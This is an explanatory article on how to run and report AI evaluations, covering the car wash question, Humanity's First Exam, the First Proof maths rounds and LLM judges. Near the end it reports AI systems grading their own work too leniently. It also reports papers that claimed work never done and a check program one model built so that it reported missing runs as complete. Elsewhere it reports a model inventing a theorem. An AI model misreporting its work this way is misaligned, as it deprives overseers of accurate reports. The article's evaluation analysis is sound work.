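- **Model and version.** "ChatGPT" is not enough. If the product doesn't show which model answered, the report should say so and state whether the account was free or paid.
- **Date.** The same product name may mean a different model a month later.
- **Settings.** These include the reasoning effort, the harness, any saved instructions, and whether the product could draw on earlier conversations.
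- **Tools.** The report should list the tools that were available and those the model used. A model that could search the web but didn't is different from one that couldn't.
- **Exact prompt.** This includes follow-up messages and the form of any files. In the Korean trial, a PDF and a set of screenshots might have produced different scores.
- **Number of attempts.** The report should say how many times the tester asked each question and which answer counted, and should mention any trial runs.

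ARC Prize comes close to this in its testing policy. It publishes its testing code and a configuration file for each model that lists its name, reasoning levels and token limits. It gives models no extra tools unless it states otherwise, and it bases each score on a single run. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more. Even a good policy therefore doesn't replace a record of what the testers did.

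The Korea Times reported the model and effort level for Claude, the prompt, and some of the tools it used. It did not name the models behind the two free products or give the number of attempts. A newspaper could fit all of these details into a few sentences, such as: "On 3 December we put 30 questions to GPT-6.2 Sol through a paid ChatGPT account, with reasoning effort on high, code allowed and web search off. We typed each question into a new conversation four times and counted every answer. The full prompts are online."

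## Checking a striking failure with repeats and variants

People can repeat a test if they have a full record of it, but striking failures usually reach the public as a screenshot of one answer. In early 2026, a question about a car wash spread this way. In the question, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. Chatbots often recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, AI sceptics on social media took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

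A genuine screenshot supports only an existence claim. The model may have been unlucky, it may have trouble with that particular wording, or it may be bad at a whole kind of question. Anyone with access to the model can usually find out which in an afternoon:

1. Repeat the question word for word at least ten times, each time in a new conversation with memory and saved instructions switched off.
2. Write variants that change the names, the numbers or the order of the options but leave the right answer the same. Ask each of them several times.
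3. Add a control question to which the model's wrong answer would be right, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift voucher. This catches a model that says "drive" whenever a car wash comes up.
4. Ask people the same questions in the same form.

| Original question | Variants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The published failure was bad luck |
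| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The model has trouble with one wording |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The model is weak at this kind of question |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | The model has learned the famous question but not the point of it |

### Fifty-three models and a car wash

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich told each model that the car wash was 50 metres away and made it choose between "drive" and "walk" and give its reasoning. He used default settings and no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question). On a single run, 11 of the 53 models said "drive". He then asked each model ten more times, and he also polled people.

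| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% (11 of 53) on the single run to 20% (106 of 530) on the repeats. Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" because only five of the 11 models that had passed the single run were right on every repeat. Those 11 models got 75% of their repeats right, and the 42 that had failed got 6% right, which is regression to the mean in both directions. One run per model was therefore enough to estimate how models did on average, but not to judge any particular model. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, passed the single run and then failed all ten repeats. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed the single run and then got six of ten right.

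Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for a model's true success rate is 72% to 100% if it gets all ten right, and 0% to 28% if it gets none right. A model with a 10% chance of getting the question right would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. So Wunderlich went too far when he wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero. Settings also matter, since the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 got eight of ten right and the non-reasoning version got none.

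Wunderlich also has a commercial interest in the result. He ran the test through the gateway of Opper, a company that sells developers access to AI models. In the forum thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the tester calls Opper "my startup". In his post, Wunderlich argues that unreliable answers are often a "context problem" and recommends Opper's tools for supplying models with context. He cites a separate experiment on a different task as evidence, and didn't report trying the remedy on the car wash question. Readers therefore have reason to discount the sales pitch, but less reason to doubt the counts, because he published the data from every run.

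### What people said

Many people had objected that humans would fail the question too. Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". He admitted he had expected far more.

Some of those people may have tapped a button without reading, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. Random tapping alone would produce the 71.5% figure only if 57% of the 10,000 had tapped at random and everyone else had read the question and said "drive". Some people apparently get the question wrong even when they read it, at least when they answer quickly.

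Wunderlich said that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but his own table puts the number at 46, since seven models scored 80% or more. He also said that GPT-5, with seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's 70% comes from one model that changed its answer between runs, while the human score of 71.5% comes from many people who each answered once. Someone who sees that the car has to be at the car wash would probably say "drive" every time. If so, most people would get this question right every time and a minority would get it wrong every time, whereas GPT-5's answers varied. Testing this would require asking the same people again.

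### Writing fair variants

The public had already tried some variants without planning to. IBM's version put the car wash 100 feet away. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* quotes a version with 40 metres and says the distance varied between users. Models failed at all these distances, so the number 50 didn't cause the failures.

Changes of wording are harder to get right. Opper later built a tool that puts a user's question to several models at once. In Opper's *I need to get my car washed*, where the car wash is "right across the street", the answer from five of seven models was to walk. In Opper's *The car wash is 5 minutes away, on foot*, the answer from three of four was to take the car. These results don't show that models do better when the distance is in minutes, because the two polls used different sets of models and the second question never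 says that anyone wants to wash a car. GPT-5.4's answer, the only one in that poll to favor walking, gave having the car washed as the main reason to take it. With the purpose left out, "walk" is a defensible answer, so the second question isn't a fair variant of the original.

A famous question also stops being a good test. In another of the polls, Sonar Pro gave the right answer, but it referred to the "AI car wash test" by name and gave the usual explanation of why models fail it. This shows that it had access to the explanation, not that it could have worked out the answer. Even so, in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models on the original question, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking, the wrong answer.

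Variants can also check a whole benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law. The paper attributes much of the drop to the models' familiarity with the original wording. Rewording can also make a question less clear, and giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop comes from that.

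### How Google DeepMind built an exam from easy questions

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repeats and variants. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple prompts, some of which include a picture. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

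Kelly and colleagues started from the same sort of material as the car wash question. They collected widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by new models, added questions from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams, and sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 basic skills. They then wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. A seed had to meet three requirements:

- It tests only one skill.
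- At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1.
- Reviewers judged that it was easy to explain (simplicity), that anyone could solve it without special knowledge (relatability), and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd (shock value).

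This produced 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families covering 20 skills. Each family has four prompts, a seed and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, with no system prompt, web search or code.

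This filter kept a seed if at least one of 20 answers was wrong, so it was much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept an exact-match question only if every model failed it. A seed that models had a 95% chance of getting right on each attempt would still have a 64% chance of passing the filter, and at 99% it would have an 18% chance. So this filter mostly removes questions that models almost never get wrong.

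### Right at least once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues report two kinds of score for repeated attempts. One is pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k are right. If a model has the same chance p on every attempt and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that is right 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of giving at least one right answer in four attempts (pass@4) and a 41% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k. Pass@k suits someone who can easily check the answers, and pass^k suits someone who will act on every answer without checking it.

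The exam applies both measures to whole families. According to Faisal, a model gets credit under "family pass^4" only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. Under "family pass@4", a model gets credit for a family it solves at least once. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on family pass^4 with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

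Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. It adds little information beyond family pass^4, because even the weakest model scored nearly 99% on family pass@4. If one right answer in 16 is enough for credit, a model that is right only a quarter of the time would get credit for 99% of families.

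### Errors that cluster

A model that gets 97% of single attempts right would get 16 in a row right 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time if its errors were independent. For single-attempt scores of 96% and 98%, the figures are 52% and 72%. The top five models got all 16 right 85.8% of the time on average, so they must answer most of the prompts correctly nearly every time and make most of their mistakes on a few.

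Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right, so its errors were equivalent to failing 12 of the 544 prompts every time. If each of those prompts had been in a different family, Astra would have lost 12 of the 136 families, or 8.8%. It would have lost even more if it had failed a larger number of prompts only some of the time, still with no more than one per family. It lost only 7.6%, equivalent to about ten families, so at least some of its errors must have fallen on two or more prompts in the same family. Changing the wording or the objects didn't get rid of the problem in those families, which points to a weakness at that kind of task.

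Whether a user can reduce errors by repeating a question depends on the pattern of errors. If a model has an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.3%. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model always gets the same 3% of questions wrong.

AI agents carry out many steps without supervision, and a common warning is that their errors compound. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, writes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks for this reason. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its errors were independent. The exam's results suggest that they aren't. A model may therefore fail a short task every time because it includes one kind of step the model gets wrong, even if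 it can complete a long task made of steps it nearly always gets right.

### People made mistakes too

Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as easy for humans to solve. Faisal reports that four people answered each seed, that at least three of the four were right on each seed in the final set, and that the average score was 90.8%. That average means one person was wrong on about 37% of the seeds. Even the car wash question, which 71.5% of people got right, would pass a three-out-of-four rule about two-thirds of the time.

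So on single attempts, the best models did better than the human raters on the seeds. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because the exam excludes the questions they most often got wrong. Nobody reported a human score for 16 answers in a row. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since people's errors surely cluster too and a careful person makes fewer slips. Still, the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra on these questions. Showing that would require giving people the same families several times.

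### What the exam leaves out

Variants and repeats are a big improvement on a screenshot, but the questions are still handpicked. Astra, the best model, gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time. Faisal writes that it fails nearly 8% of the time, but that figure is the share of families in which it gave at least one wrong answer. Both figures apply to questions chosen because some model had failed them, and Astra would presumably do better on an ordinary sample of easy questions. The requirement for shock value also favours mistakes that look ridiculous over dull ones that may do more harm, such as copying a date wrongly from a form.

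Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all models. Rojas reports that these included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, so the error rate on those was at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures. The text-only results are more relevant to someone who only types questions into a chatbot, because the overall score mainly reflects trouble with images.

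LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that the exam isn't an independent evaluation and that Google DeepMind runs it. Google sells some of the models it ranks. The exam did rank two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, above Google's own on single attempts, which is some reassurance. But of the five models Google chose to filter the seeds, two were Google's, two Anthropic's and one OpenAI's. Later Google and Anthropic models may share weaknesses with those earlier ones, which could have widened OpenAI's lead a little. Google also keeps 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but means outsiders can inspect only the other 112.

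The exam's next questions will be handpicked too. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise. This is a good way to find weaknesses nobody had thought of. But the number of submissions won't measure how common such failures are, because contestants have no reason to report the questions that models got right. And if each new edition replaces solved questions with ones that models still get wrong, models could keep improving without their scores reaching 100%.

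### Why measure reliability separately

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best and hide how often it fails on easy tasks. If a model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, or solves one problem and fails a nearly identical one, people are left unsure where they can use it. For automated, urgent or critical work, they need to be confident that it will succeed every time.

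They say that earlier benchmarks tested repeats or variants, but that they know of none that tested both together on basic text and image tasks. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), an earlier benchmark called ReliabilityBench (2024) expanded each question into 27 prompt variations and recorded the success rates of 189 people in the US and the UK, but none of its questions used pictures.

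Kelly and colleagues' results support the argument for a separate measure. In their main comparison of 12 models, family pass@4 scores all lie between 98.5% and 100%, while family pass^4 scores run from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the nearly identical pass@4 scores could easily choose the cheapest model and then find that it makes mistakes in most families of easy questions.

Requiring sixteen right answers in a row is still arbitrary. A person asking one question needs the single-attempt score, while a company processing a million forms needs the error rate on its own forms. Publishing the number of right answers for every prompt would let both work out the figure they need.

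## Grading the answers

A count of right answers is only as reliable as the marking. A tester can compare each answer with a key, or ask experts or another AI model to judge it. All three methods have caused problems in well-known tests.

### Answer keys

Grading with an answer key is cheap, fast and the same for every candidate, but it works only for questions with one short answer. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath has a whole number or a formula as its answer so that software can grade it.

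The answer key can contain errors. If a share e of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who knows everything scores 1 − e, because the correct answers to those questions don't match the key. A candidate who gets a share a of the questions right, and never repeats the key's mistakes, scores about a(1 − e). Errors in the key therefore shrink the differences between candidates, so if 20% of the official answers are wrong, a true gap of ten points looks like eight. A candidate who makes the same mistakes as the question-writer gains marks, and a score above 1 − e suggests that this has happened or that the candidate has seen the key.

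Humanity's Last Exam has this problem in chemistry and biology. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for biology research, used its own literature-searching agent and human experts to check the text-only questions in these subjects. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have only made a handful of oganesson atoms, and chemists expect it to be a solid. FutureHouse partly blamed a rule that let reviewers skip a full check of a question's reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers responded with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

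Both figures only approximate the share of wrong answer keys, because a published paper or an expert can contradict a right answer. If they were exact, a perfect candidate would score 71% or 82% in these subjects. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up less than a fifth of the exam, so these errors alone would take only three to five points off a perfect overall score. A loss of that size matters a lot for models scoring near the top, though it hardly mattered when models scored below 10%.

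Epoch AI had to make a bigger correction in June 2026, when it released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always make its answer key wrong, so a model that answered every problem correctly could have scored anywhere from 58% upwards on the earlier version. Professional mathematicians had written these problems for an organisation that specialises in testing AI, so a newspaper's answer key to ten questions surely deserves a check by a second person too.

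A quick way to find errors in an answer key is to look at questions where several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. But if the tester rechecks only those questions, corrections can only raise the models' scores. The recheck should also include a random sample of questions where the models' answers were marked correct.

### Fowler's judges

A breakup message has no answer key to grade it against. In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, ran dozens of contests between chatbots on tasks people use them for. *In the battle of AI chatbots, who comes out on top?* (Fowler, 2026) describes how the chatbots explained contracts and scientific papers, answered hard research questions, edited photos, and wrote work emails and breakup messages, among other tasks. The judges included bestselling authors, reference librarians, a renowned scientist and a Pulitzer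 Prize-winning photographer.

Fowler reports that ChatGPT won none of the contests and that even the winners rarely earned what would be a passing grade for a human. The judges thought Anthropic's Claude wrote a better breakup text than Fowler did. ChatGPT beat a top doctor on one real medical question, but it also gave advice that could have seriously hurt someone.

The best feature of these trials is their judges, since a reference librarian knows what a good answer to a research question looks like. The summary is harder to interpret, because a chatbot that wins nothing can still be the best one to have. Suppose ChatGPT scores 70 in each of four contests, while two rivals take turns scoring 75 and 50. ChatGPT wins none, but it averages 70 and each rival averages 62.5, so it would be the best choice for someone who wants a single chatbot for everything. Fowler's advice to use different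 tools for different jobs suits people who are willing to switch.

A "human passing grade" is also a point on the judges' scale, not a score earned by people who did the same work. In the breakup contest, however, a man did compete against Claude, and he lost.

With tasks like these, it matters a great deal whether the judges know who wrote each answer. A judge who dislikes AI may find a text cold once they know a machine wrote it, and one who is enthusiastic about AI may be too lenient. Hiding the names helps, though a chatbot's style can still give it away. Blind marking matters much less for questions with checkable answers, like Sumner's about oil or Fowler's about how many buttons an iPhone has, which most of the chatbots got wrong.

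### First Proof's informal first round

Grading mathematical proofs depends less on taste, but it is hard because a problem can have many correct proofs and a bad one may fail at a single line. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in an experiment called First Proof. Most came from lemmas, which are intermediate steps in larger papers. The mathematicians had already answered the questions, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, and had kept the answers off the internet and out of talks. They posted the proofs encrypted and made them readable on 13 February, about a week after publishing the questions.

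The team had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's best public models. Given one attempt each, the models struggled with many of the final ten. Abouzaid and colleagues cautioned that the set was too small to be a benchmark and that they had not specified a grading scheme.

Anyone could try the questions with any system. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten. But the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, and they could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own.

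OpenAI, for example, said that it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules, but the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people engaged with the problems. Either way, the suggestions probably helped, because choosing an approach is a large part of solving a research problem. A proof found this way shows what a model can do under a mathematician's supervision, which is a weaker claim than the one First Proof set out to test.

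"At least six of ten" is also a pooled score, from an unknown number of systems and attempts.

### The refereed second round

The organisers ran the next round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *First Proof Second Batch*:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each proof, and some of the authors revised theirs.
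2. The authors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which solved none of the final ten. The team dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published results.
3. Between 28 May and 1 June, the team ran four AI systems on its own cloud account. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.
4. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to referee the solutions. Two or three of them read each one under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, with the AI system's identity hidden.
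5. The editors turned the referees' reports into a single verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

Some referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. The editors told them to call revisions minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap without anyone checking the repair. They also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

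OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro entered without a harness. Academic teams built the other three systems. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the UCLA system used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
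| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
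| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

The best system passed on six of the ten problems, and at least one of the four passed on seven. A lead of one problem is far too small to rank the top three. ProofCouncil also failed problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers thought it would plausibly have earned a "flawless" on that problem, since it had done at least as well as plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other one.

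The scores depend heavily on the pass mark. If only flawless solutions had counted, the four systems would have scored 2, 1, 2 and 0. If solutions needing major revisions had also counted, they would have scored 7, 6, 6 and 1. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gave the best system "six or seven" because some answers were borderline. The organisers' pass mark seems reasonable, because mathematicians apply much the same standard to each other's papers.

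Problem 3 shows how much the referees had to use their judgement. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. The authors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, though they suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their argument but proved the inequality for other values of p, including a family that appeared to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, although the answer would have failed if it had been graded against a key containing the authors' answer.

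Grading against an answer key can also give credit for a flawed proof. Problem 5 asks for a proof or disproof that an equation has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does and claimed a complete proof. The referees found that it had cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty lay in that technical difference. According to the organisers, a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. On problem 4, the same model made up a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer trivially from it.

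A solution could pass even if a journal would not have accepted it. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system copied his arguments, including the labels, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. One referee, whom they say readers can identify, found it "pretty shocking" that a list of cited papers omitted "mine". The solution still passed because the referees gave correctness the most weight.

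### Did humans outperform AI?

Two days after the results came out, Nature reported them under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Castelvecchi (2026) wrote that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. Husain (2026) followed in Gulf News with *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Aperiodical Maths News (2026) reported that humans had solved all the problems.

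According to Castelvecchi's article, First Proof only accepted problems that their contributors had already solved. The human side therefore had full marks before the test began, and even a perfect AI system could only have tied.

No mathematician took this test. The AI systems had one day for all ten problems, while each author or team answered only its own problem, chosen from those it had managed to solve, and took as long as it needed. Problem 7 took a few hours, problem 1 several days, problem 5 four to five weeks, and problem 6 four to five months of serious effort.

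The same method can also make AI win. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark that nobody had solved before. On those five problems, AI scores five and humans score zero. This comparison is just as unfair, because it uses only problems that the AI is known to have solved.

The June results do support the narrower claim that, on three of the ten problems, none of the four systems produced a passing proof in a day, although mathematicians had found one. No system made substantial progress on problem 4. Larry Guth, who contributed it, estimated that it had taken him about two weeks as a postdoc, at a third of his working time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. This is some evidence of a real weakness, though three problems are very few.

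To support the headline, the test would need mathematicians who work in the right fields, have never seen the problems, and try them under a stated time limit. Judging by the authors' estimates, these mathematicians would probably do badly in a day. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang, who wrote the human solution to problem 10, expected a strong graduate student in the subfield to need two or three weeks for it. Specialists chosen for each problem and given a few weeks on it might well have beaten all four systems, but nobody measured how people do under either time limit.

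The organisers could also have given the referees the authors' own proofs under animal names. This would have shown how often the same referees ask for revisions to human work, though it would not have removed the advantage of choosing solved problems.

### The third round

First Proof repeated the exercise in October 2026 with ten new problems, whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own, and the other four were harnesses: a new version of ProofCouncil, Anthropic's Siege, MerLean and Humanize. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October.

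ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and Astra solved seven for $36, according to First Proof's (2026) press release of 14 October. Every solution from the open-weight system contained major errors. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the entrants together matched the authors. People still beat the best single system by ten to nine, by the reasoning of Nature's headline.

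The press release describes nine as two more than ProofCouncil's previous result, which implies seven in June, but the June verdicts add up to six. The discrepancy may come from a revised view of a borderline answer or from credit for problem 6. If the June result was seven, the improvement was two problems rather than three.

The organisers changed the marking to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with missing citations no longer has to be put in the same category as one with a small mathematical gap. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

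They also introduced negative marks, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and a blank scores zero. An answer with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a system should answer only if p is above 50%. Without the penalty, it should always answer. Discouraging wrong answers matters in research because a specialist may need days to find the flaw in a plausible proof.

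### Using a model as the judge

In June, thirty specialists spent two days grading 39 solutions. Few testers can do that, so many use a language model as the judge. It can grade thousands of answers overnight, but someone has to check that it grades accurately.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did some of this checking. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for follow-up ideas to their own papers. The 15 ideas covered subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published them. Nine AI systems each had to carry out and write up all 15 ideas, producing 135 papers.

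Nobody had done the research, so there was no answer to compare the papers with. Instead, the scientists set conditions in advance for a successful paper. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into detailed lists of yes-or-no questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the lists and task descriptions. The AI systems had all the conditions before they started. GPT-6 Astra then judged every paper four times. A paper passed an item on the list if it passed that item in at least three of the four judgements.

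A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** it contains no invented or untraceable results. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records are all there. One paper passed, by Astra, and it had also passed on integrity.
- **Sufficiency:** the work achieves what the scientist asked for. No paper passed.

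None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The judge found that 90 of them didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the system had never done.

The zero is partly a result of the pass mark, because a paper failed a condition if it failed any single item. Astra's papers passed about 84% of the items drawn from the scientists' directions, the best result of the nine systems. If a condition had 20 such items and the passes were independent, an Astra paper would have a 3% chance of meeting it. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the items, four of Astra's 15 papers met the sufficiency condition.

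The judge also faulted 128 papers for inadequate files or records, such as a missing timestamped plan. The complaint is fair, since such records let a reader check that a system didn't change its plan after seeing the results, but keeping poor records is different from getting the science wrong. The judge flagged 83 papers for missing the scientists' targets, which leaves 52 that failed for other reasons.

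To see whether Astra judged as the scientists would, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists who wrote the original papers anonymised follow-ups by three of the AI systems. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the lists covered each criticism and, if so, whether Astra's verdict agreed with it.

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the lists | Astra agreed, of those covered |
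|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

These figures pool all the criticisms. Averaging by paper instead raises agreement on quality to 69%, so "about two-thirds" is a fair summary of the last column. But that summary leaves out the criticisms that the lists never covered. Of the 73 comments on quality, the lists covered about 55, and Astra agreed on about 35, or 48% of all 73.

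In one disagreement, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge, Astra, missed this and gave the paper high marks on the point because it compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist knew about the comparisons but thought they didn't explain the design. Lee and colleagues accept that judgements of this kind still need an expert.

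The perfect agreement on whether papers met their goals is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms and so mainly tests whether the judge notices faults. A judge that failed every paper on every item would presumably agree with nearly all the criticisms. The scientists considered none of the papers a success, so the study couldn't test whether Astra would recognise a successful one.

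Astra also judged its own papers, and ranked them first. None of the papers the scientists checked were Astra's. Favouritism can't explain the main result, since Astra failed all of its own papers too, but it could have widened Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5. To test consistency, Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 52 of the papers. Astra gave the same overall grade in all four judgements for 87% of these, and Claude did so for 58%. Lee and colleagues chose Astra as the main judge for this reason, but noted that a consistent judge can still be wrong. Having both models judge all 135 papers, and publishing both rankings, would show whether each favours its own work.

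The AI systems' checks of their own work were worse. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 attempts and found that the system had judged its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program that used the same schedule to check for missing results, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

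Even a fairly accurate AI judge can mislead when good answers are rare. Suppose that 5% of answers are good, and that the judge fails 10% of the good ones and passes 10% of the bad ones. It will pass 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14% of the answers, nearly three times the true share, and about two-thirds of those passes will be mistakes. A tester can estimate both error rates by mixing in good and bad answers that experts have already marked, without telling the judge which they are. If errors turn out to be this common, an expert should at least read every answer that the judge passes.

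## Stating what the result shows

Suppose a newspaper asks a model ten tax questions and it gets nine right. A reader might conclude that it would do as well on the same ten again, that it can handle similar questions, that it knows tax, or that it could do a tax adviser's work. The evidence needed is harder to gather for each successive conclusion.

| Conclusion about | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
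| The same questions, asked again | Repeats in new conversations |
| Similar questions | Variants that change the wording and numbers but keep the logic |
| The whole field | Many questions, drawn by a fixed rule from a list of what the field contains |
| Professional work | Samples of real work, judged by people who would use it, with the time spent checking it |

A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate from 60% to 98%, even if the newspaper drew the questions at random from all areas of tax. If all ten questions were about income tax, the score shows very little about how well the model answers questions on inheritance tax.

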